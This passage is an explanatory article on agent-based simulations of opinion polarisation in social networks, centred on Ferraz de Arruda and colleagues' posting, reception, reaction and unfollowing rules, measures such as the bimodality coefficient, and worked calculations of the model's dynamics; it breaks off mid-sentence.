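# How posting and reception rules shape opinions in simulated social networks

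## Opinions, networks and the measures of polarisation

Users of an online social network choose what to post, and a ranking algorithm determines which of their friends see it. Both affect which opinions people see, and people sometimes change their own opinion after seeing another. Opinion dynamics, a field shared by sociologists, physicists and computer scientists, studies how these small changes add up across a population. One question in the field is which ways of posting and ranking split the population into opposed camps and which bring it to agreement.

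In *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, Keijzer and Mäs (2022) reviewed the arguments about whether personalised feeds, as is commonly feared, drive the two sides of a debate apart by surrounding people with content they already agree with. They found the evidence inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that polarisation describes the distribution of opinions in a population rather than any one person's opinion. Even a perfect account of how one person reacts to one post would not settle the question, because each reaction changes what that person posts or whom they follow, which changes what other people see next.

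Researchers use agent-based simulation to work out such chains of reactions. They write a program containing many simulated individuals (agents), give each a simple rule of behaviour, let them interact for many steps and look at the resulting pattern. The pattern can differ from anything the rules seem designed to produce. Keijzer and Mäs recall the segregation models of Schelling and Sakoda, in which agents are content to be a local minority and move only when, for example, more than 70 per cent of their neighbours belong to the other group. The simulated city still segregates, because every move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods and may push someone else over the limit.

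Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues built such a simulation around posting and ranking in *Modeling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization* (2021), and published a revised version as *Modelling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization* (2022). Each agent is a user whose opinion on a single issue is a number b between -1 and +1. The two ends are opposite extremes and 0 is neutral, so two agents can be at most 2 apart. The network is a list of who is friends with whom. In most runs it had about 1,000 agents, paired at random, with an average of eight friends each. Opinions start at random, with every value from -1 to +1 equally likely. The agents then post, receive posts, shift their opinions and sometimes change friends, under rules that depend on the distances between opinions.

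### Three older ideas about influence

The oldest models of opinion change use averaging. In the model the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, following work by John French in the 1950s, each agent replaces its opinion in every round with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of its contacts. The weights are fixed and non-negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. Suppose two agents start at -0.6 and +0.6, and each gives weight 3/4 to itself and 1/4 to the other. After one round they are at -0.3 and +0.3, after two at -0.15 and +0.15, and the gap keeps halving. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) describes the general result that averaging models of this type end in consensus as long as the network is connected. This made real disputes hard to explain. Robert Abelson, who had studied such models alongside research on divided communities,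 wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get a distribution with two peaks. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replace averaging with a different rule. Their agents react to a post, whose content may differ from the poster's own opinion, and move by a fixed step, however far the post is from their own opinion.

Bounded confidence gives one answer to Abelson: agents ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. According to Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), Krause and Hegselmann presented such a model in 2000, as did Deffuant and colleagues independently. In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), an agent takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own, itself included. They started 625 agents at random points on a scale from 0 to 1. The run ended with 38 separate opinions when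 ε was 0.01, two camps when it was 0.15, and consensus when it was 0.25. (On a scale from -1 to +1, these values of ε double.) The two camps form because agents at the ends of the scale have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch up. The bunches then pull in agents from the thinner regions near them. Eventually a gap wider than ε opens in the middle, and after that neither side influences the other. No agent becomes more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also limit influence by distance, but instead of a sharp cut-off in the listener they use a probability that a post gets through, set mainly by the posting and ranking rules.

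The third idea is repulsion, in which agents move away from views they dislike. Flache and colleagues illustrate it with a small change to the averaging rule. Rewritten for opinions between -1 and +1, the rule shifts an agent's opinion by μ × (1 - distance) × (the other's opinion - its own), where μ sets the speed. The agent moves closer when the distance is below 1 and away when it is above 1, because the middle factor turns negative. With μ at 0.5, an agent at +0.3 who meets one at -0.9 is 1.2 away and moves to +0.42. From random starting opinions, this rule produces two camps at opposite ends of the scale, because extreme agents push moderates towards the far end and the moderates pull their like-minded contacts with them. Modellers justify the rule with psychological theories that people want to differ from those they dislike, but experiments are needed to show whether people react to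 posts this way. In the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, repulsion is random, and a recipient is more likely to move away the further the post is from the recipient's opinion.

The effect of a simulated feed on polarisation depends on how the model assumes readers react to what they see. Keijzer and Mäs compare models with repulsion to models in which like-minded people make each other more extreme by sharing new arguments. A feed that shows people more content they agree with reduces polarisation in the first kind, because it prevents hostile encounters, and increases it in the second.

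### Four outcomes

Simulations of this kind can end in consensus, a flat distribution or a bimodal distribution. In a consensus, the opinions form one narrow peak, which need not be at the centre. A population in which everybody ends near +1 has also reached consensus, although social psychologists call a group's move to a more extreme shared view "group polarization". A flat distribution has about the same number of agents at every opinion, as at the start of a run. A bimodal distribution has two peaks with few agents between them, which is what polarisation usually means in the modelling literature.

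Unlike polarisation, echo chambers depend on friendships as well as opinions. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, use "polarization" for an opinion distribution with two well-separated peaks, one on each side of neutral, and "echo chambers" for cases where the same split appears in who interacts with whom.

A population can have divided opinions without echo chambers. Take eight agents with four friends each, where four agents hold the opinion -0.8 and four hold +0.8. There are no echo chambers if each agent has two friends in its own camp and two in the other. Echo chambers exist if each agent is instead friends with all three others in its own camp and only one agent in the other, although the eight opinions are the same. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found divided opinions without echo chambers in their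 simulations, and they compare these outcomes to debates in which people who disagree keep talking.

### The bimodality coefficient and balance

With thousands of runs to classify, researchers want a number that separates one peak from two. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues use the bimodality coefficient, BC, which for large samples is

BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3)

Skewness and kurtosis are both calculated after subtracting the mean from every opinion and dividing by the standard deviation. Skewness is the average of the cubes of the resulting values. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows in magnitude when one tail is longer than the other. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the same values. It is large when a few agents lie very far from the mean. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so that the normal (bell-shaped) curve has a value of zero.

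For a small sample of n agents, the 3 in the formula becomes 3(n-1)²/((n-2)(n-3)), but with 1,000 agents this is 3.009, so the correction hardly matters. Using the wrong kind of kurtosis matters more. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues write only "kurtosis" beside their formula. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), whose paper *Good things peak in pairs* they cite for the measure, specify excess kurtosis and note that some software returns ordinary kurtosis. For a flat distribution, ordinary kurtosis gives 0.21 instead of the correct 0.56.

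Opinions spread evenly from -1 to +1 have zero skewness, a variance of 1/3 and an average fourth power of 1/5. Their kurtosis is therefore (1/5)/(1/3)² = 9/5, their excess kurtosis is -6/5, and their bimodality coefficient (BC) is 1/(9/5) = 5/9. This value is the benchmark, and a higher BC suggests two peaks while a lower one suggests a single peak. A normal curve has zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis, so its BC is 1/3. If half the agents sit at -1 and half at +1, every agent is one standard deviation from the mean, so kurtosis is 1, excess kurtosis is -2, and BC is 1, the highest value possible in a large sample.

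BC is also 1 when 99 of every 100 agents sit at +1 and one sits at -1, which most people would call a consensus with a dissenter. The dissenter lies almost ten standard deviations from the mean, so skewness is about -9.85, its square is 97.01, and excess kurtosis is 95.01. BC is therefore (97.01 + 1)/(95.01 + 3) = 1. Any split between two points gives the same value, because kurtosis then equals skewness squared plus one.

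Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues noticed that BC performed poorly when the two peaks were of unequal size, and they added a second measure called balance. To calculate it, they count the agents with opinions below zero and those with opinions above zero, then divide the smaller count by the larger. Two equal camps give 1, and the 99-to-1 split gives 1/99, or about 0.01.

| Opinions | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | BC | Balance |
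|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from -1 to +1 | 0 | -1.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Narrow bell curve around 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Narrow bell curve around +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | about 0 |
| Half at -1, half at +1 | 0 | -2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per cent at -1, 99 per cent at +1 | -9.85 | 95.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Balance means little by itself, since a consensus at the centre scores as high as two equal camps. BC and balance together distinguish the cases in the table, but they can be misleading in others. BC doesn't measure the distance between the peaks. If half the agents are at -0.05 and half at +0.05, BC and balance are both 1, the same as if the agents were at the two extremes, even though their opinions are nearly identical. And because balance always divides the agents at zero, two equal camps at +0.2 and +0.9 get a balance of 0.

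BC can also misjudge the number of peaks. Pfister and colleagues constructed a distribution with one peak and a long tail that scored above 5/9. A similar distribution with a real second peak scored lower, because the second peak made it less lopsided. BC can also miss a second peak. A distribution made of two equal bell curves, centred the same distance either side of zero, has two peaks once that distance exceeds one standard deviation of either curve, but its BC does not pass 5/9 until the distance reaches about 1.85 standard deviations. In *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and 'Free Choice' Saccades*, a study of eye movements, BC exceeded 5/9 in 45 of 180 sets of reaction times, whereas a comparison of fitted curves favoured two peaks in 117. BC also has no standard significance test. Pfister and colleagues suggest running it alongside the dip test, which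 measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak, and looking at the histogram when the two disagree. In a simulation, a BC somewhat above 5/9 is therefore weak evidence of two camps, and a value near 1 is good evidence only once the positions and sizes of the peaks are known.

### The neighbour map

Neither BC nor balance takes friendships into account, so each gives the same value for both eight-agent networks above. To look for echo chambers, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues plot each agent as a point, with its own opinion on the horizontal axis and the average opinion of its friends on the vertical axis. With a thousand agents the points overlap, so the researchers colour the plot by density, lighter where there are more agents.

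In the eight-agent network with friendships split evenly, every agent's friends average 0, so the points lie on the horizontal axis at (-0.8, 0) and (+0.8, 0). In the other network, an agent at +0.8 has three friends at +0.8 and one at -0.8, which average +0.4. The points move to (-0.8, -0.4) and (+0.8, +0.4), so one group is now in the lower left quarter of the map and the other in the upper right. This is the pattern to look for, because it means that agents on each side of the issue have friends who lean the same way as they do.

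A consensus appears on the map as a single spot, because agents and their friends hold the same opinion. The random start of a run gives a horizontal band, because agents' opinions are unrelated to their friends'. With eight friends each, the friends' averages scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the band is much narrower than the range of opinions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues call this pattern "diverse". They show maps from single runs, which avoids a problem with averaging. If some runs end with everybody near +1 and others near -1, a map averaged over the runs has two bright patches in the corners and looks like echo chambers, although every run ended in consensus.

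Echo chambers require two groups in opposite corners, but according to the 2022 version of the paper, this is not sufficient, because like-minded agents must also interact mainly with each other. An average can conceal a mixed group of friends. Someone at +0.8 with six friends at +0.8 and two at -0.8 has a friends' average of +0.4 and lands in the upper right quarter, even though two of the friends belong to the opposing camp. In a network with a ranking algorithm, being friends with someone also doesn't guarantee seeing their posts. If the algorithm mostly delivers posts between people who disagree, two camps could be far apart on the map while most of the posts that reach each camp come from the other.

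## The rules for posting, reception, reaction and unfollowing

In each step of the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the program picks an agent at random and gives it an item, such as a news story, with a random opinion. If the agent posts the item rather than ignoring it, the ranking algorithm determines separately for each of the agent's friends whether to deliver the post. Each friend who receives it moves 0.1 toward or away from the opinion in the post, and a friend who moved away may then drop the poster and befriend someone else. The program repeats these steps until the opinion distribution settles, which the researchers usually judged by BC. Settling takes many steps because each one affects only a handful of agents. One run the researchers plotted lasted 15 million steps, or about 15,000 turns for each of 1,000 agents.

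Every stage is random, with probabilities that depend on the distances between opinions. The poster's opinion is b_i, the friend's is b_j and the item's is θ. Posting depends on the distance between item and poster, x = |θ - b_i|. Reception and unfollowing depend on the distance between poster and friend, y = |b_i - b_j|. The friend's reaction depends on the distance between item and friend, |θ - b_j|.

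Most of the formulas use the square of a cosine, which lies between 0 and 1 and so can serve as a probability. cos² is 1 at an angle of 0, 1/2 at π/4 and 0 at π/2, then rises back to 1 at π and repeats.

### Posting

The program draws θ so that every value from -1 to +1 is equally likely, regardless of who the agent is or what opinions others in the network hold. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues intend the items to represent information from outside the network. The agent controls only whether to pass an item on, and the researchers tested three posting rules and a mixture of them.

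Under polarised posting, the probability of sharing an item is

cos²(πx/2)

An agent always posts an item that matches its own opinion exactly, posts half of the items at a distance of 0.5, and posts none at a distance of 1. Beyond 1, the probability of posting rises again and reaches 1 at a distance of 2. This rise represents users sharing items in order to object to them. Only agents near the ends of the scale often post such distant items. An agent at -0.9 posts an item at +1 with probability 0.98, while an agent at 0 is never more than 1 away from any item, so it posts only items fairly close to its own view.

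Similarity posting uses the same formula up to x = 1 and sets the probability to zero beyond that. It describes users who share what they like and never share the other side's material. Uniform posting has a probability of 1 at every distance. It describes users who pass on everything regardless of content, and it also serves as a baseline in which posting has no slant. In the mixed population, each agent gets one of the three rules at random, with equal probability, and keeps it for the whole run.

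The rules also differ in how much agents post. Averaged over all possible items, an agent under polarised posting shares half of the items it sees, whatever its opinion. Under similarity posting, an agent at 0 also shares half, but an agent at either end shares only a quarter, because it never shares the half of all items that are more than 1 away from it. Similarity posting therefore has the side effect of making moderates the most active users.

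Under polarised posting, an agent at +1 and an agent at -1 share the same items at the same rates, because each is equally likely to post items from either end of the scale. Real users with such opposed opinions would post in different tones, one praising what the other mocks. The model has no way to mark a post as criticism, so a friend who receives an item at -1 from an agent at +1 reacts as if the agent had endorsed it.

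Later papers use other names for these rules. *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno, 2023) calls polarised posting "controversial" and similarity posting "aligned". *Dynamical opinion clusters exploration suite* (de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno, 2025), a software paper, renames the two stages from the original "post transmission" and "post distribution" to "posting" and "receiving".

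### Reception

Once an agent has posted, the algorithm works out a separate probability of delivery for each friend. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used two families of reception rules:

Type I: cos²(πy/2 + φ)

Type II: cos²(πy/4 + φ)

The researchers fix the phase φ before a run. Changing it shifts the curve sideways, which changes the opinion distances at which posts are likely to be delivered. The table gives the probability of delivery at five distances.

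| Reception rule | y = 0 | y = 0.5 | y = 1 | y = 1.5 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, φ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Type I, φ = π/4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Type I, φ = π/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Type I, φ = 3π/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Type II, φ = 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Type II, φ = π/4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Type II, φ = π/2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
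| Type II, φ = 3π/4 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

Type II is the easier family to interpret. At φ = 0 it acts like the personalised feeds people worry about, delivering posts between like-minded friends and blocking them between opponents. At φ = π/2 it does the reverse. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues defend both settings as ways a company might hold users' attention, since agreement may please people and quarrels may keep them engaged. Type I at φ = 0 delivers posts to the friends whose opinions are closest or most distant, and to nobody at a distance of 1. Type II at φ = π/4 has the same pattern but delivers at most half of the posts.

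The curves repeat whenever φ increases by π, so a phase of π has the same effect as a phase of 0. Many of the published examples use φ = 1.473, which is slightly below π/2 (about 1.571) and gives nearly the same probabilities as π/2.

The phase also affects how many posts get through. At the start of a run, when opinions are evenly spread and friendships are random, type II delivers about 70 per cent of posts at φ = 0 and about 30 per cent at φ = π/2, because two randomly chosen friends are more often close in opinion than far apart. The two settings therefore differ in how many posts users receive, as well as which ones. The researchers' baseline, equal reception, delivers every post regardless of the distance between opinions and represents a network without a ranking algorithm.

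Reception does not depend on what a post contains, as Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, an extension of the model. Suppose two friends both hold the opinion +0.8, with type II reception at φ = 0 and uniform posting. If one of them meets an item at -0.9 and posts it, the algorithm is certain to deliver it because the friends agree with each other, and the recipient gets a post 1.7 away from their own opinion. With similarity posting, the same algorithm would deliver only items the poster found agreeable. A feed that favours like-minded friends therefore shields users from opposing content only if those friends select posts that fit their own opinions.

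### Reaction

A friend who receives the post moves toward it with probability

1 - |θ - b_j|/2

and otherwise moves away from it. The probability of moving toward the post falls in a straight line from 1, when post and friend agree exactly, to 0, when they are at opposite ends of the scale. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a straight line for simplicity. For the idea that people move away at all, they cite research in which social media users became more extreme after seeing opposing views.

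Each move is 0.1. If θ is higher than b_j, a friend moving toward the post goes from b_j to b_j + 0.1, and a friend moving away goes to b_j - 0.1. If θ is lower, the signs swap. A move that would carry an opinion past -1 or +1 stops at that limit.

The average effect of a post follows from these rules. If the post is a distance d from the friend, the average shift toward the post is

0.1 × (1 - d/2) - 0.1 × d/2 = 0.1 × (1 - d)

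On average, a post attracts an agent if it is less than 1 away from the agent's opinion and repels the agent if it is more than 1 away. The averaging rule with repulsion described by Flache and colleagues changes direction at the same distance, but under that rule an agent barely moves when the other opinion is almost the same as its own. Here, an agent at 0.30 who receives a post at 0.32 has a 99 per cent chance of jumping to 0.40, well past the post. Agents therefore keep moving even in a consensus, which appears as a narrow peak in the distribution of opinions.

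The value 0.1 was a compromise because larger moves blurred the final distributions and smaller ones made the runs much slower, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues explain in the 2021 version.

Recipients react to the post and never to the poster's opinion. One sentence in the 2022 article has the recipient moving closer to or further from the poster's opinion, b_i, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Elsewhere in the article, the researchers write that friends receive only the post and that the poster's opinion does not influence them directly. The 2021 version defines the move relative to the post, θ, as do de Arruda and colleagues in their 2023 paper. Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022), who tested the model against platform data in *The drivers of online polarization*, also describe neighbours moving closer to or farther from the opinion in the post. (Their article prints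 the same formula for both types of reception, which must be a slip.)

In most other models, agents influence each other by showing their own opinions. In *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), a recent simulation of recommendation strategies, a new post always carries its author's current opinion. Posts in such a model can only express opinions that agents already hold, so once everyone agrees, no new post expresses a different view. In the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, new items keep arriving from across the whole opinion scale, however much the agents agree.

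The posting rule determines how much disagreement enters the network from outside. If every agent holds the opinion +0.8 and the algorithm delivers every post, 41 per cent of deliveries under uniform posting still move the recipient's opinion away from the post. This falls to about 33 per cent under polarised posting and 12 per cent under similarity posting, because agents discard more of the items far from their own opinions before anyone else sees them.

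### Unfollowing

A recipient who has moved away from a post may then end the friendship with its poster. The probability depends on the distance between the two users:

cos²(πy/2) if y is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise

The chance of unfollowing is close to 0 for friends just over 1 apart, 0.5 at a distance of 1.5 and 1 at a distance of 2. The recipient replaces the friend with an agent picked at random from the rest of the network, so the total number of friendships stays the same. The new friend's opinion may be no closer to the recipient's. When opinions are evenly spread, the chance that the new friend is also more than 1 away is 15 per cent for an agent at +0.3 and 50 per cent for an agent at +1.

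A user can unfollow a friend only when they disagree with both the post and the friend who posted it. They keep a like-minded friend whose post they dislike, and they keep an opponent whose post they move toward, at least for that step. The post must also reach the user, so an algorithm that hides opponents' posts from each other indirectly preserves their friendships. Under type II reception, two friends whose opinions are 1.5 apart see each other's posts 15 per cent of the time at φ = 0 and 85 per cent of the time at φ = π/2, which gives them almost six times as many chances to unfollow each other.

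According to PyPI's *DOCES*, the online documentation for the authors' simulation software, the program measures the distance between the recipient and the poster after the recipient has moved. The chance of unfollowing is 2 per cent at a distance of 1.1, but almost 10 per cent if the recipient has just moved from there to 1.2.

The evidence behind this rule is thin. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues were inspired by a study in which Kwak, Moon and Lee found that Twitter users were less likely to unfollow people who had acknowledged them. That finding concerns attention rather than disagreement and does not support any particular curve. Ferraz de Arruda's team also ran the model with friendships fixed to find out how much unfollowing matters.

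### One step with numbers

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues illustrate the rules with an agent at -0.9 who meets an item at -0.4, in a population that uses polarised posting and type II reception with φ = 0. The item is 0.5 away from the agent, so the probability of posting is cos²(π/4) = 0.5. In the example, the agent posts it.

The agent has four friends, at 0.2, 1.0, -0.3 and -0.9. The table shows what happens to each of them.

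| Friend's opinion | Distance from poster | Chance of delivery | Chance of moving toward the post | What happens | Chance of unfollowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.70 | moves away, to 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.01 | – | does not receive the post | – |
| -0.3 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.95 | moves toward it, to -0.4 | – |
| -0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | moves away, to -1.0 | 0 |

The friend at 0.2 is 0.6 from the post, so its chance of moving toward the post is 1 - 0.6/2 = 0.7. In this example it moves away, which leaves it 1.2 from the poster. Its chance of unfollowing is then cos²(0.6π), or about 0.10. Here it does unfollow, and the program links it to a random agent instead.

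The friend at -0.9 has the same opinion as the poster but moves away from the post, which is more moderate than either of them. The friend ends at the extreme, -1.0, which is 0.1 away from the poster, and cannot unfollow. This case also shows why the sentence about b_i cannot be right. The friend and the poster start at the same point, so "away from the poster" would not specify a direction, as "away from the post" does.

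The researchers chose an eventful step so that every rule would apply. Once the agent has encountered the item, the chance of this exact sequence is about 1 in 900. Half the time, the agent would not post and the step would end. When it did post, each of the two friends who moved away would have been more likely to move closer than to move away.

### Simplifications

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues name three limits of their model. Agents see every post that the algorithm delivers, whereas real users scroll past much of their feed. The algorithm never adapts its reception rule during a run. All ties are mutual, so an agent who unfollows a friend also disappears from that friend's feed, whereas on platforms such as Twitter, one user can follow another without being followed back.

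Later work by members of the same group has removed some of these limits. De Arruda and colleagues made ties one-way in 2023, so that posts travel only from a user to that user's followers. Oliveira and colleagues gave each agent a memory of recently received posts. When an agent's turn comes, it meets a new random item with probability μ, and otherwise considers reposting the item at the top of its memory. When μ is 1, agents never repost and every item is new, as in the original model. With parameters that led to consensus at μ = 1, lowering μ to 0.1 produced two opposed camps, so the steady supply of new outside items affects the results. The memory limits only what agents can repost, and they still react to every post they receive.

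Version 0.1.0 of the software, released in September 2026, lets researchers replace the cosine curves with their own functions and give different agents different rules. According to PyPI, however, these functions cannot depend on time or on the changing state of the network during a simulation. The algorithm therefore still cannot learn from what users click on, as a real ranking system does. Researchers set the policy φ in advance, and it stays the same even if it polarizes the population.

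## Simulations with fixed friendships, one rule varied at a time

The full model changes opinions and friendships together, so it is hard to tell which rule produced a given result. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore also ran the model with unfollowing switched off. In one set of runs, the algorithm delivered every post and only the posting rule varied. In another, agents posted every item and only the reception rule varied.

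The papers report how opinions ended up in these runs but offer little explanation. The rules are simple enough for short calculations to supply reasons. The calculations below use the published rules and are not the researchers' findings.

### The runs

The runs used the usual settings: random networks of about 1,000 agents with eight friends each on average, and moves of 0.1. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran each combination of rules 50 times and chose the number of steps by hand.

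The paper reports testing 33 values of φ between 0 and 2π. The phases in its example plots, such as 0.49, 1.47 and 2.65, are all multiples of π/32, which would fit 33 evenly spaced values from 0 to π. The difference is harmless because the reception curves repeat every π. The simulations could locate the phase at which an outcome changes to within 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the spacing.

With equal reception, polarised posting produced two peaks, similarity posting produced one peak and uniform posting produced a flat distribution. The mixed population had a BC slightly below 5/9, the value for a flat distribution. All agents reacted to posts the same way and the algorithm delivered everything, so the results differed only because agents discarded different items.

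### Uniform posting

When nobody discards anything, the posts an agent receives are a random sample of all items. Suppose the agent's opinion is b. A post above b moves the agent up if it attracts, which has probability 1 - (θ - b)/2. A post below b moves the agent up if it repels, which has probability (b - θ)/2, or -(θ - b)/2. The two expressions differ only by the 1, so the overall chance of moving up is the share of posts that lie above b, minus half the average of θ - b. The share above b is (1 - b)/2. Items average 0, so the average of θ - b is -b. The chance of moving up is therefore

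(1 - b)/2 + b/2 = 1/2

at every opinion.

For example, an agent at +0.8 has only 10 per cent of posts above it, and these pull it up 95 per cent of the time. The other 90 per cent lie below it, at an average distance of 0.9, and push it up 45 per cent of the time. The agent therefore moves up with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5. Most posts lie below the agent, but so many of them repel it that posts overall have no net effect.

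Each agent's opinion therefore moves at random. After 100 received posts it has typically moved about 1, or half the length of the scale, if it has not reached an end. Since a move that would pass +1 or -1 stops there, an agent that has reached an end can from then on hold only the 21 opinions -1, -0.9, ..., +1. An agent at +1 is equally likely to stay or to drop to +0.9, and an agent at +0.9 moves up to +1 half the time. When all 21 values hold the same number of agents, equal numbers move in each direction between neighbouring values on average, so the distribution stays flat, as it does in the simulations. The runs also start flat, so the distribution looks the same throughout, even though individual agents move all over the scale. If the agents all started with the same opinion, their opinions would spread out.

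The exact balance, and therefore the flat baseline, depends on the assumption that the probability of attraction falls linearly with distance. Suppose the chance of repulsion at distance d were (d/2)² instead of d/2, so that moderately distant posts repelled agents less often. An agent at +0.8 would then move up only 34 per cent of the time, and opinions would gather around the centre without any influence from the posting rule or the algorithm.

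### Similarity posting

Under similarity posting, agents post central items more often than extreme ones. If opinions are evenly spread, a random agent posts an item at 0 with probability 1/2, but an item at +1 or -1 with probability 1/4, because half of the agents are more than 1 away from it. The extra central posts upset the balance found under uniform posting, so an agent at +0.5 moves down by about 0.007 per received post on average. This drift is small compared with the random steps of 0.1, but it is always toward the centre.

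The pull toward 0 strengthens as more agents gather there. Once most are near 0, an agent at +0.5 moves toward them by about 0.032 per post. Every post a central agent sends is within 1 of its own opinion, and most are much closer.

A group that forms away from the centre drifts back. If all agents are at +0.8, they post items between -0.2 and +1, and 72 per cent of these posts lie on the central side of the group because more of the scale is on that side. All the posts are within 1 of the group, so on average each one moves the receiver's opinion toward it. This shifts the group toward the centre by about 0.025 per received post. The shift is smaller for groups nearer the centre, about 0.004 at +0.5 and 0.0001 at +0.2, because the end of the scale cuts off only items that the agents would rarely have posted anyway. The calculation therefore predicts a single peak in the middle region, but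 not necessarily at exactly 0, because the pull toward the centre is so weak there.

### Polarised posting and the mixed population

Polarised posting is harder to work out, because agents also share items they strongly disagree with. To find the average effect of agent i on a friend j, take each item that i might meet and multiply the chance that i posts it by the average shift it would cause in j, which is 0.1 × (1 - d) toward an item at distance d. The posting probability, cos²(π(θ - b_i)/2), can be rewritten as 1/2 + (1/2)cos(π(θ - b_i)). The constant 1/2 is the same as uniform posting at half the volume, so it causes no net movement. Averaging the cosine term over all items gives

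expected move of j = -(0.1/2π) × sin(π(b_j - b_i))

for each item that i meets, counting those it doesn't post.

If j is above i by less than 1, the sine is positive and j moves down, toward i. If the distance is more than 1, the sine is negative and j moves away. The effect is strongest at distances of 0.5 and 1.5, where it is 0.016 per item. Because i posts half of the items it meets, that is 0.032 per post. The choice of items therefore makes j behave as if it were attracted to friends less than 1 away and repelled by more distant ones, even though j never sees i's opinion.

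For example, suppose a friend is at +0.5 and a poster is at -1. The poster shares items near -1, which it likes, and items near +1, which it wants to criticise. The items near -1 are about 1.5 from the friend and tend to push it away, toward +1. The items near +1 are only about 0.5 from the friend and tend to pull it toward +1. The model does not mark criticism, so these items have this effect even though the poster is criticising them.

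An agent at +1 would have the same effect on this friend, because agents at the two ends post the same items at the same rates. Both camps push everyone above 0 toward +1 and everyone below 0 toward -1. A camp of 100 agents at -1 is therefore as secure against 900 opponents at +1 as against 100, since the opponents' posts help keep its members at -1. Agents still cross the middle occasionally by chance, and the average effect favours neither direction, so the two camps should end up about equal in size.

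The formula explains why two extreme camps persist but not why they form in the first place. In a flat population, the pulls from nearby agents and the pushes from distant ones cancel at every opinion. The same formula could also gather agents at the centre if slightly more of them were there to begin with. In a population that is symmetrical around 0, the average move of an agent at b is

-(0.1/2π) × C × sin(πb)

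where C is the average of cos(πb) over all agents. This cosine is 1 at the centre and -1 at both ends. A surplus of agents at the ends makes C negative, and then agents on both sides of 0 move outward, which adds to the surplus. A surplus at the centre makes C positive and draws agents inward.

The limits at ±1 plausibly explain why opinions collect at the ends. If agents were spread equally over the 21 possible opinions, C would be -1/21, or about -0.05, because the 21 values include both ends. In a random starting population of 1,000 agents, C typically differs from 0 by only about 0.02 in either direction. The limits would therefore slightly but steadily favor the ends, and the posts would then amplify this effect, though this last step is a heuristic argument. If any agent can be friends with any other, balancing the outward push against the random steps gives about eight agents at each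 end for every agent at 0, and a BC of nearly 0.8. The network could change these figures.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues describe the overall result for the mixed population as apparently a combination of the other distributions. The posting rule affects only what an agent sends. All agents receive posts from friends of every type and react to them in the same way, so each agent is subject to the combined influence of all three posting rules. The thirds therefore don't form separate distributions, with the polarised posters splitting into camps and the similarity posters converging.

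When the distribution of opinions is flat, the uniform posters supply about 52 per cent of the posts, the polarised posters 26 per cent and the similarity posters 22 per cent. The uniform posters cause no net movement, and neither do the polarised posters while the distribution stays flat. Only the similarity posters pull opinions toward the centre, and their pull is less than a quarter as strong as in a population made up entirely of them. A nearly flat distribution with slightly more agents in the middle has a BC just below 5/9, as in the simulations.

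### Changing the reception rule

In the other set of runs, agents posted everything and the algorithm varied. The algorithm ignores what a post contains, so the posts it lets through are still a random sample of all items. An agent that receives a post therefore still has an even chance of moving up or down, regardless of the reception rule or who the agent's friends are. Under uniform posting, the reception rule can change how often agents move, but it cannot pull them together or push them apart.

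Differences in how often agents receive posts are enough to produce peaks in the number of agents at each opinion. Suppose agents at one opinion receive posts twice as often as agents at the next. If both groups were the same size, twice as many agents would leave the first opinion for the second as would come back. The flows balance only when the first group is half the size of the second. Agents therefore collect at the opinions where they move least often. Once the population settles, the number of agents at each opinion is inversely proportional to how often agents there move.

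The same relation can appear in the mathematics of random motion. *Stochastic search with space-dependent diffusivity* (Tung and Lawley, 2026) studies particles that diffuse faster in some places than in others. Their density depends on whether a particle's position before or after each tiny move sets the size of that move. If the position before the move sets it, the density is inversely proportional to the diffusivity, which measures how fast the particles spread. If the position after the move sets it, the density is flat. Tung and Lawley note that neither convention is correct in general, so a modeller has to choose one on physical grounds. The opinion model leaves no such choice, because the program uses an agent's current opinion to determine delivery and only then moves the agent. Its agents therefore collect where they move least.

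What remains is to work out how often agents at each opinion receive posts. For a population spread evenly from -1 to +1, and assuming that an agent's friends are a fair sample of it, the chance of receiving a given friend's post is the average of the reception curve over all possible friends. For type II reception, an agent at b receives a post with probability

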